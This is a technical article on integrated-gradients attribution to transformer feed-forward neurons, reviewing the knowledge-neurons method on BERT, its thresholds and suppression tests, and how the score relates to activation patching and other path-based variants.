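# Integrated gradients for attributing language model predictions to feed-forward neurons

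## Feed-forward neurons and the ways to score them

Integrated gradients divides a neural network's output among the quantities that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to find which pixels of an image, or which words of a sentence, a network's prediction rested on. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) applied it to neurons inside the language model BERT, searching for those behind single facts, such as the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Later work has applied versions of it to Meta's Llama models. Someone who knows which few neurons drive an answer can try to suppress the answer, edit it, or check how the model arrived at it. But the neurons the method identifies depend on several settings, including a starting value, a path and a cut-off score.

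### What a feed-forward layer computes

BERT and Llama are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and updates those vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it read, so a token's vector is a running total of the layers' contributions, called the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

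In BERT, a feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out bias terms, the layer turns an incoming token vector $r$ into

$$\mathrm{FFN}(r)=\mathrm{GELU}(rW_1)\,W_2,\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. In BERT-base, the version that Dai and colleagues studied, $r$ has 768 coordinates, $W_1$ expands it to 3,072, and $W_2$, the down-projection, brings the result back to 768. A neuron is one of the 3,072 numbers in the middle, after GELU and before $W_2$:

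$$h_i=\mathrm{GELU}(r\cdot k_i),$$

with $k_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_1$. The model has 12 such layers, which makes 36,864 neurons for every token.

Llama's feed-forward layers have a gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its nonlinearity with two matrices whose results multiply each other coordinate by coordinate. At an equal parameter count, the variant known as SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.679 for GELU (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Meta adopted SwiGLU in *LLaMA* (2023) and kept it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula, which *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) gives for both Llama and Mistral, is

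$$\mathrm{FFN}(r)=\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(rW_{\text{gate}})\odot rW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}},\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The neuron here is the product of the two branches,

$$h_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(r\cdot g_i)\,(r\cdot u_i),$$

because this product is what the down-projection receives. A gated neuron therefore has two vectors with which it reads the residual stream, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and one with which it writes, an anatomy that *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) uses to sort neurons into classes. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 per token.

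GELU never falls below about −0.17, so a BERT neuron is either clearly positive or close to zero. Gating lets a Llama neuron be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because the factor $r\cdot u_i$ can take any value. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 30 of Llama that is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. For such a neuron, zero lies in the middle of the range rather than at the bottom.

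### One neuron, one output vector

Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix amounts to adding up the rows of the matrix, each weighted by one of the numbers. Both kinds of layer therefore reduce to the same sum,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(r)=\sum_i h_i\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th row of the last matrix. Training fixes $v_i$; the prompt decides only how much of it the layer adds. Some models also have a bias, which appears in the version of the sum in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) as a constant vector that belongs to no neuron.

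This makes the neuron a natural candidate for attribution: each one controls a separate term of the layer's output, and setting it to zero removes exactly that term. Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __", an example from Dai and colleagues, with Dublin as the answer. To make its prediction, the model compares the final token vector with an embedding $e_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary. Each dot product is a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one neuron does to this prediction if one passes over layer normalisation and whatever later layers do. It multiplies the unnormalised probability of Dublin by

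$$\exp\big(h_i\;e_{\text{Dublin}}\cdot v_i\big).$$

They read a positive exponent as raising the word's probability. But softmax divides by the total over all words, so Dublin's probability rises only if its factor exceeds the probability-weighted average factor across the vocabulary. A neuron that promotes every European capital equally doesn't change the ratio of Dublin's probability to London's.

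Reading neurons' output vectors is only of limited help in finding the Dublin neurons. The same team had graduate students look for shared concepts among the 30 words that each of 120 GPT-2 output vectors promoted most. The students could match 37% of the words to a concept, against 16% for random vectors, so the vectors carry some readable content, but most of the words fitted no pattern. A layer's output also combines the effects of many neurons. In the 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word that the layer as a whole ranked highest was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

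Another argument for choosing neurons over the model's other coordinates is that GELU and SiLU act on each hidden coordinate separately. Rotating the hidden axes would therefore change what the layer computes, which may lead training to align useful features with those axes. No such function acts on the coordinates of the layer's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this difference explains one of their results on Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than output coordinates to account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

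### Gradients and patching

The simplest score is the size of a neuron's activation. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this works poorly in GPT2-large and Llama-7B, since a very active neuron may be promoting a competing word. A useful score therefore has to depend on which word is the answer.

So one first picks a target output $F$, such as the probability of Dublin, or the logit of Dublin minus the logit of Paris. The gradient $\partial F/\partial h_i$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when one nudges neuron $i$ and lets the rest of the model respond. Because the neuron affects the model only through its term in the layer's output $o$, the chain rule gives

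$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}=v_i\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}.$$

This resembles the dot product of $v_i$ with the embedding of Dublin, except that the direction $\partial F/\partial o$ accounts for everything later layers do with the vector. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every neuron.

A rate is not yet a contribution. **Gradient times activation** multiplies it by the distance between the neuron's actual value $h_i$ and a baseline $b_i$, often zero:

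$$\mathrm{GA}_i=(h_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}.$$

This score is how much $F$ would change between the baseline and the actual value if the rate of change at the actual value held throughout. In a linear model the rate is constant, so the score is the coefficient times the value.

**Activation patching** makes the change and looks. Write $F_i(a)$ for the target output when one sets neuron $i$ to $a$ and reruns the later part of the model. Then

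$$\mathrm{AP}_i=F_i(h_i)-F_i(b_i),$$

which measures how much of the output the model actually loses when $b_i$ replaces $h_i$. With $b_i=0$ the procedure is zero ablation. A mean over many texts is another common replacement, and Arora and colleagues note that zero, though simpler, may push the model into states it does not normally enter.

The replacement can also come from a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed prompt with a different correct answer, such as "The capital of France is __" for the Irish example. The scores then reflect only what distinguishes Ireland from France, whereas a zero baseline covers everything the neuron contributes. Suppose a neuron responds to the words "capital of" and takes the value 3 on both prompts. Zero ablation may well show a large effect, because the prediction depends on the question being about capitals. If the replacement comes from the French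 prompt, $h_i-b_i$ is zero, so both scores are zero.

Patching measures a neuron's effect more directly, but it needs a separate run for each neuron. Covering one token position takes 36,864 runs in BERT-base and 458,752 in Llama 3 8B. Gradient times activation needs one forward and one backward pass with a zero baseline. If the baseline comes from a second prompt, it also needs a forward pass on that prompt, and researchers call the method attribution patching because it gives a linear estimate of the result of patching.

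Gradient times activation can miss a neuron's effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, replacing the value changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero. Language models have similar plateaus. In the softmax, for example, the derivative of a word's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model gives Dublin a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when it gives 99%. This shrinks every neuron's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of neurons stays the same. Plateaus deeper in the model can shrink the gradients of some neurons but not others, which changes the ranking.

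### Integrated gradients for inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to collect the gradient along the whole way from baseline to actual value. They defined the method for a network's inputs. Let $x$ be the input, here the embeddings of the words in "The capital of Ireland is __" strung together into one long vector, and let $x'$ be a baseline input. The **integrated gradient** of coordinate $j$ is

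$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, with all coordinates moving together. The score measures how much of the total change in $F$ along that line is due to coordinate $j$. Adding up the scores of all coordinates in the embedding of "Ireland" gives a score for the word. On the function with the plateau, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score, 1.

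The scores of all the coordinates add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that the authors call completeness. If the model gives Dublin a probability of 0.80 on the prompt and 0.01 at the baseline, the scores sum to 0.79. In practice one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)\approx(x_j-x'_j)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}.$$

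Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 integration steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the scores do not add up to roughly the total that completeness requires, the number of steps $m$ is too small.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline of all-zero embeddings for text. The paper admits that no sentence has such embeddings, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. Consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it receives all the credit. If $x_1$ is raised to 1 before $x_2$ is raised to 3, the output changes only while $x_2$ is rising,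 so $x_2$ receives all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders splits the credit equally. The paper proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but says it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other" when comparing the straight-line result with the equal split.

### From inputs to neurons

An experimenter can change each word's embedding freely, because nothing else in the model determines it. The model computes a neuron in BERT's ninth layer from a residual stream to which all the earlier layers have contributed, and neurons in later layers depend on that neuron. A baseline of zero is easier to interpret for a neuron than for an embedding, because it means that the layer leaves out $v_i$. But the formula for inputs does not specify how the other neurons should change as one of them changes. Dai and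 colleagues changed a single neuron from zero to its actual value and let the model compute the others. Other methods change a whole layer together, or change the input embeddings and let the model recompute the neurons. Arora and colleagues compare several of these extensions and warn that they are not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms that justified the method for inputs, such as completeness.

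## The original procedure and its suppression tests

Dai and colleagues posted their paper in 2021 and published a revised version in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2022. Both versions score neurons with the same formula, but the thresholds, the number of facts, the comparisons and the results differ.

### From a fact to a few neurons

The procedure starts from a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. A prompt states the fact with a mask token in place of the answer. BERT reads the whole sentence at once and predicts the missing word at the mask's position. Dai and colleagues score only the neurons at that position, so each prompt has 36,864 candidates. Their target output $F$ is the probability that BERT gives to the correct answer, which has to be a single word.

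With a baseline of zero, and with $F_i'$ for the derivative of the function $F_i$ from activation patching, the attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=h_i\int_0^1 F_i'(\alpha h_i)\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{h_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}F_i'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}h_i\right),\qquad m=20.$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on the Irish prompt. The sum uses the gradients at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 4. If those 20 gradients average 0.03, the neuron's score is 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. Twenty steps is the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues had found sufficient for attributing predictions to inputs.

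The next step applies an attribution threshold. For each prompt, the 2022 version keeps every neuron that scores more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. If the highest score is 0.12, the cut-off is 0.024. Because the threshold is relative, at least one neuron is kept whenever any score is positive, even if no neuron matters much to the answer. A single neuron with a very high score can also exclude others. If the highest score were 0.30, the cut-off would be 0.06, and a neuron scoring 0.05 would be dropped even though its own effect had not changed. Neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer have negative scores and never pass.

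Some neurons that pass may respond to the prompt's wording rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore repeat the scoring on paraphrases and keep only the neurons that recur. The paraphrases come from ParaRel, a dataset with several expert-written templates per relation. For the language of a work, the templates include "[X] was written in [Y]" and "The language of [X] is [Y]". A neuron that responds to the word "written" should drop out on the second template, leaving those tied to the fact.

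The sharing threshold sets the percentage of prompts on which a neuron must recur. In the 2022 version, it starts at 70% and moves up or down in steps of 5 percentage points until the facts of a relation have between 2 and 5 neurons on average. The effect of each step depends on the number of templates. With 20 templates, the largest number in ParaRel, each step changes the requirement by one prompt, but with four, the smallest number the authors allowed, lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% changes nothing because a neuron must still recur on three prompts.

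This adjustment forces the number of neurons per fact into a set range, so the small number is not a finding about BERT. The 2021 version used fixed thresholds of 0.3 times the maximum score and 50% of the prompts, and found 5.99 neurons per fact, which is above the later version's range.

Paraphrasing also does not remove one kind of false positive. A neuron that promotes capital cities in general will recur on every paraphrase of the Irish question, because all of them ask for a capital. Removing it would require counterfactual prompts, such as the one about France. The open-source research group EleutherAI lists these as a planned addition to *knowledge neurons*, its reimplementation of the method.

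### One neuron or a whole layer

The printed formula describes a single-neuron path, along which only the activation of neuron $i$ changes, so each neuron needs its own 20 gradient evaluations on every prompt. With 36,864 neurons and nine prompts, this requires $36{,}864\times 20\times 9$, or about 6.6 million, evaluations per fact.

Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, on Nvidia V100 graphics cards. The printed formula would require about half a million evaluations per second, which is hardly credible for a model of BERT's size on that hardware. The time fits a joint path much better, where all 3,072 neurons of a layer move from zero to their actual values together. A single backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them, so the count falls to $12\times 20\times 9=2{,}160$ evaluations, or about 160 per second.

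According to the documentation of EleutherAI's *knowledge neurons* library, searching for neurons in all of ParaRel, including the suppression tests, takes about a day on one good graphics card. For the 27,738 facts in the 2022 experiments, that would average about three seconds per fact.

So both implementations probably compute something closer to

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i^{\text{joint}}=h_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha h^{(l)})}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha,$$

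where $h^{(l)}$ is the vector of all the neurons in layer $l$ at the mask's position. This is an inference from the running times, and neither group's description of the method states it. The difference could affect which neurons pass the threshold. Halfway along a single-neuron path, one neuron has half its value and its neighbours are at full strength. If the neighbours alone are enough to make BERT nearly certain of Dublin, the probability hardly moves and the gradient stays small. Halfway along the joint path the neighbours are at half strength too. BERT may then be much less certain, and the same neuron can have a much larger gradient.

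### The comparison with raw activation

Dai and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on BERT-base-cased, a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters. They dropped ParaRel's relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations with 27,738 facts. The average relation has 8.63 templates, enough to make the sharing threshold a meaningful filter.

For comparison, they ranked neurons by raw activation, $h_i$, and applied the same two filters, again choosing thresholds to leave 2 to 5 neurons per fact. They then set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

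| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in correct probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in correct probability, neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Raw activation selects many of the same neurons whatever the question, because a neuron that is strongly active on most prompts is selected on most prompts. Two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a manufacturer, share nearly half their neurons. Integrated gradients selects almost entirely different neurons for different relations. Two facts with the same relation still share about 30% of their neurons, so not every selected neuron is specific to one fact. Some may respond to the relation, and others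 may promote an answer that several facts share, such as "English" as the official language of many countries. The overlap counts do not distinguish between these cases.

The suppression result is harder to dismiss. Zeroing four of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons removes more than a quarter of the correct answer's probability. Zeroing a similar number of very active neurons does almost nothing, so the drop depends on which neurons are zeroed, not just on how many or how active they are.

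It is less clear how much of this success is due to the integral. Raw activation is a weak comparison because it ignores the answer, which any gradient-based score takes into account. Dai and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, gradient times activation, though their survey of earlier work mentions it as a reasonable starting point. They could have computed it without any extra gradients. In the printed sum, the gradient for $k=20$ is the gradient at the actual activation, and multiplying it by $h_i$ gives gradient times activation with a zero baseline. Running the same suppression test on neurons chosen using this term alone would have shown whether the other 19 terms made any difference.

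Activation patching is also missing from the comparison. Suppression is zero ablation applied to a group of neurons at once, so a natural alternative is to zero each neuron alone and keep those whose removal lowers the probability of the correct answer the most. This takes one run per neuron for each fact, which is too slow for 27,738 facts but feasible for a sample. The suppression test is also partly circular. If a neuron's score is computed exactly along a path that changes only that neuron, it equals the effect of zeroing the neuron, so the test partly repeats the measurement used to choose the neurons. The test adds information about whether the effects of several neurons combine, but it can't establish that the neurons store the fact, because zeroing a neuron that only passes information along would also lower the probability.

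A percentage change in probability does not show how likely the answer was to begin with. A fall of 29% takes Dublin from 0.80 to 0.57, but it also takes an answer that BERT was never going to give from 0.010 to 0.007. ParaRel contains many facts that BERT gets wrong. In the 2021 version, BERT chose the right place of birth for 2.62% of people and the right occupation for 1.09%, compared with 43.33% for citizenship. For relations like place of birth, it is hard to justify describing the selected neurons as the ones that express a fact the model knows. The 31% rise in the doubling experiments must depend on answers with lower starting probabilities, because a 31% rise from 0.80 would exceed 1.

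### Unrelated facts

In the 2021 version, Dai and colleagues tested the neurons selected for one fact on both that fact and an unrelated one, but did not compare their method with another. They drew 50 facts at random from each of the 34 relations, 1,700 in all. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of its own answer by 37.03% and that of an unrelated fact's answer by 0.39%. Doubling them raised the probability of the fact's own answer by 46.42% and lowered that of the unrelated answer by 0.15%.

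The effects on the fact itself are larger than in 2022. One would expect this with 5.99 neurons per fact instead of 4.13, but the set of facts and the thresholds both changed, so comparing the two versions can't show how much either change contributed.

EleutherAI repeated both tests on BERT-base-uncased, which ignores capitalization, using the thresholds of the 2021 version. The documentation of *knowledge neurons* describes the results as similar, except that suppression affected unrelated facts somewhat more. It suggests that this happened because EleutherAI only required unrelated facts to have a different identifier in ParaRel, and two identifiers may belong to the same fact. The replication makes a coding error in the original less likely, at least for the main effect. It doesn't address the choice of rival methods, because EleutherAI ran the same selection procedure and added no rival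 method.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to the 2021 results of Dai and colleagues because most of the correct answer's probability remains after its neurons are removed, so those neurons cannot contain all of the model's information about the question. The objection is stronger for the 2022 results, where about 71% remains.

The same commenter doubted that 0.39% was a negligible effect on unrelated facts, because the intervention removes only about 0.016% of the neurons. The commenter estimated that if each further removal of this size did the same damage, removing a tenth of all neurons would cut the probability of correct answers by a factor of 50, though compounding the reported figures gives a factor of about 11. BERT's training includes dropout, which sets a random tenth of certain values to zero, and the commenter argued that a model trained this way should be less affected by losing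 neurons. The comparison is imperfect because BERT applies dropout to the output of a feed-forward layer rather than to the hidden neurons, and because the selected neurons are not a random sample. But the commenter's underlying point is sound. A small average effect on one other fact per test does not show that a neuron has no other function, since the neuron could matter a great deal for a few facts and not at all for the rest.

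In one of its examples, the 2021 version of the paper lists the neurons for three facts. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 appears both for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. The two facts have different relations, subjects and answers, but both answers are cities, so the neuron may appear for both because it helps BERT name cities.

### Activations on text from the web

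The suppression tests, like the selection, used ParaRel's relations and facts. To check whether the neurons respond to a fact in unfamiliar wording, Dai and colleagues collected new sentences through the Bing search engine. In the 2021 version, they used three sets of ten sentences for each fact. Sentences in the first set contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked. Those in the second contained the subject but not the answer, with a random word masked. The third set was drawn at random from the whole collection.

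The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on the sentences with both subject and answer, 0.020 on those with only the subject, and −0.018 on the random ones. The neurons therefore respond to more than the subject's name, and they do so even in sentences not written as test prompts.

But the groups also differ in their hidden word, which is the answer in the first group and usually some other word in the others. The measurement comes from the mask, where BERT predicts the hidden word. A neuron that becomes active whenever "Baku" is a likely prediction would therefore produce the same three averages, even if it had nothing to do with capitals. A better control would keep "Baku" as the hidden word but use sentences about other topics, such as the city's climate or football clubs.

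The paper's examples come close to this. Among the ten sentences for Azerbaijan, the neurons were most active on one that called Baku the country's capital and largest city, with a value of 9.40. They were least active on one about the time of sunrise in Baku, with 0.54. Both sentences contain Azerbaijan and hide Baku, so the difference must come from the rest of the wording. It may still reflect how easily BERT could guess the hidden word: a sentence about a capital city leaves one good candidate, while the sun rises in every town in Azerbaijan. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need BERT's probability for Baku in each sentence. (The values in these examples are on a different scale from the 0.451. Some are as low as −0.50, below GELU's minimum, so they can't be plain averages of the neurons' activations.)

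### Erasing and replacing facts

Setting a neuron to zero changes one run of the model. Dai and colleagues also permanently edited the output vectors $v_i$ of the selected neurons, which are part of the model's weights. To erase a whole relation, they took the neurons that belonged to at least five of its facts and replaced their output vectors with the embedding of BERT's token for unknown words. In the 2021 version, editing 27 neurons lowered BERT's accuracy on people's place of work from 32.40% to 12.80%, and editing 18 neurons lowered its accuracy on citizenship from 43.33% to 26.44%.

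They checked for side effects by measuring perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) on prompts about other relations. It rose from 142.0 to 144.7 after the citizenship edit and from 135.7 to 154.2 after the edit for place of work. The place-of-work edit removed the larger share of its target and also did more damage elsewhere, raising perplexity by about 14%. Overwriting a vector removes the neuron's original contribution and also makes the neuron push the model towards the unknown-word token whenever it is active. Some of the lost accuracy may come from that push.

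They replaced a single fact by subtracting the embedding of the old answer from the output vectors and adding the embedding of the new one. The 2021 version gives three examples. BERT predicted that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, and after an edit to four neurons it predicted Apple. The other two edits changed its predictions to French for the official language of Haiti and Python for the language of the software framework CherryPy. As the LessWrong commenter noted, all three replace a wrong answer with the right one, which BERT may already have ranked close behind. If so, a small change would be enough, and editing many other neurons might have worked too. The 2022 version controlled for this by making the same edits to randomly chosen neurons. It used that control only in the editing study, so raw activation is the only baseline in the suppression tests.

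## What the mathematics says the score measures

The formula that Dai and colleagues print moves one neuron from its baseline to its actual value, and on such a path the integral has an exact solution. By the chain rule, the derivative of $F_i(b_i+\alpha(h_i-b_i))$ with respect to $\alpha$ is the gradient times the distance $h_i-b_i$. Therefore

$$(h_i-b_i)\int_0^1 F_i'\big(b_i+\alpha(h_i-b_i)\big)\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}F_i\big(b_i+\alpha(h_i-b_i)\big)\,d\alpha=F_i(h_i)-F_i(b_i)=\mathrm{AP}_i.$$

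The exact attribution score on a single-neuron path equals the activation-patching effect for any baseline and target output. If setting a neuron to zero lowers the probability of Dublin from 0.80 to 0.68, its score with a zero baseline is 0.12, however the gradient varies along the path. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and requires only that $F_i$ be continuous, and differentiable except at isolated kinks.

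For one neuron, then, integration approximates the result of patching, but more slowly. The unmodified run already gives $F_i(h_i)$, so patching needs only one more forward pass, while 20 integration steps need 20 forward and 20 backward passes and still leave some numerical error. A commenter on *Interpretability*, a post in which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research defends integrated gradients, asked whether the method wasn't "strictly slower than an ablation to a baseline". The replies conceded this for a single connection between two features, but said the method becomes faster when one wants scores for all the connections between two layers, because one backward pass covers many features.

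The saving in compute depends on neurons sharing a path. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use integrated gradients with 10 steps as a more accurate estimate of patching than gradient times activation, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes it the same way. Marks and colleagues give the extra compute as the number of steps times the depth of the model. It does not depend on the number of components, which is only possible if components at the same depth share their runs. The formula in Arora and colleagues also moves a single neuron, yet they count 10 backward passes for a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Like the running times of Dai and colleagues, this count suggests a joint path, on which neurons move together, although the formula moves only one. On a joint path, a neuron's score no longer has to equal its patching effect.

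### Two neurons that interact

Suppose the later layers combine two neurons, $a$ and $b$, into an output $F$. Each neuron has an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0.

In the first case $F=ab$, so the output needs both neurons. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1 at the actual values, so gradient times activation is 1. Zero ablation also gives 1, because the output falls from 1 to 0 when $a$ does. On the joint path both neurons equal $\alpha$, the gradient is $\alpha$, and the score is

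$$\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12.$$

In the second case $F=a+b-ab$, which is 1 if either neuron is 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, or 0 at the actual values. Zeroing $a$ changes nothing, since $b$ alone keeps the output at 1. The joint path gives

$$\int_0^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\tfrac12.$$

| Score for each neuron | $F=ab$ | $F=a+b-ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 |
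| Zero ablation (exact single-neuron path) | 1 | 0 |
| Joint path | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Gradient times activation agrees with ablation here because both functions are linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. The joint path gives a different result only because it also changes $b$.

Zero ablation gives each of two cooperating neurons credit for the whole output, so their scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1. It makes the opposite error with redundant neurons, scoring each 0 although zeroing both would remove the entire output. The joint path gives each neuron one half in both cases, because it averages the effect of adding $a$ when $b$ is present and when $b$ is absent. For the product, these effects are 1 and 0, and for the redundant pair they are 0 and 1.

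Each neuron's score on the joint path shrinks as the group grows. If $k$ neurons must all be active, or if any one of $k$ is enough, each receives $1/k$. Zero ablation gives each neuron 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, whatever the size of the group.

This changes which neurons pass a threshold. Suppose an output is the sum of 1 from an independent neuron and 1 from a group of six cooperating neurons. With a cut-off at 0.2 times the highest score, as in the 2022 procedure, zero ablation keeps all seven neurons. The joint path gives each member of the group 1/6, or about 0.17, so only the independent neuron passes. If the group instead consists of four redundant neurons, zero ablation drops all four, while the joint path gives each 0.25 and keeps them. Dai and colleagues suppress the selected neurons together, which would reveal the redundant group that individual ablations miss.

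Marks and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much such interactions matter in a trained model. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they scored directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active features. Gradient times activation estimated the patching effects well except in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated them. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there. If the features shared paths, strong interactions within a layer should have made its scores differ from the patching effects, so curvature was probably the bigger problem in those places. Neurons may behave differently, since they are usually less sparsely active than these features.

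### Three extensions to hidden activations

Arora and colleagues compare three extensions, two of which vary the input embeddings and one of which varies the activations directly. Let $x(\alpha)=x'+\alpha(x-x')$ be the interpolated input, and let $h_i(\alpha)$ be the value the model computes for neuron $i$ on that input.

**Conductance** comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?* It measures how much of the inputs' integrated gradients flows through a neuron:

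$$\mathrm{Cond}_i=\sum_j(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Computing this directly requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input coordinate. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the formula is equivalent to a path integral over the hidden layer. The sum of $(x_j-x'_j)\,\partial h_i/\partial x_j$ over all inputs is simply the rate at which the neuron changes along the path, so

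$$\mathrm{Cond}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_i}\Big(h_i(x^{(k)})-h_i(x^{(k-1)})\Big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of $n$ steps. Each gradient is multiplied by the change in the neuron during that step.

**IG-inputs** follows the same inputs but averages the gradients first and multiplies by the neuron's total change afterwards:

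$$\mathrm{IGinp}_i=\big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_i}.$$

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Arora and colleagues write that the three seem to have arrived at it independently of conductance.

**IG-activations**, the method of Marks and colleagues, leaves the input at $x$ and moves the activation itself:

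$$\mathrm{IGact}_i=\big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F\big(x;\ h_i=h_i^{(k)}\big)}{\partial h_i},\qquad h_i^{(k)}=h_i(x')+\tfrac kn\big(h_i(x)-h_i(x')\big).$$

Replacing $h_i(x')$ with zero gives the formula of Dai and colleagues. Their formula also describes a single-neuron path unless the layer's other neurons change too.

Conductance and IG-inputs differ when a neuron changes unevenly along the path. Suppose a layer has only one neuron, with $h=\alpha^2$ along the path, and the output is $F=h^2$, which rises from 0 to 1. Conductance is $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\cdot2\alpha\,d\alpha=1$, the correct total. IG-inputs multiplies the neuron's total change, 1, by the average gradient, $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=2/3$. It gives too little weight to the end of the path, where the gradient is largest and the neuron changes fastest.

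Conductance has an oddity of its own when the baseline comes from a counterfactual prompt. The neuron for "capital of" had the same value on the Irish and the French prompts, so patching it between them has no effect. IG-inputs and IG-activations also give it zero, because they multiply by the difference between the two values. But the neuron may rise and fall again while the embedding of "France" turns into that of "Ireland", passing through vectors that represent no word. Let $a=4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which starts and ends at 0, let $b=\alpha$, and let $F=ab$. The conductance of $a$ is

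$$\int_0^1\alpha\,(4-8\alpha)\,d\alpha=-\tfrac23,$$

and that of $b$ is $+\tfrac23$. The output is 0 on both prompts, and patching either neuron alone changes nothing. A search for positive scores would still select $b$, purely because of what happened between the two prompts.

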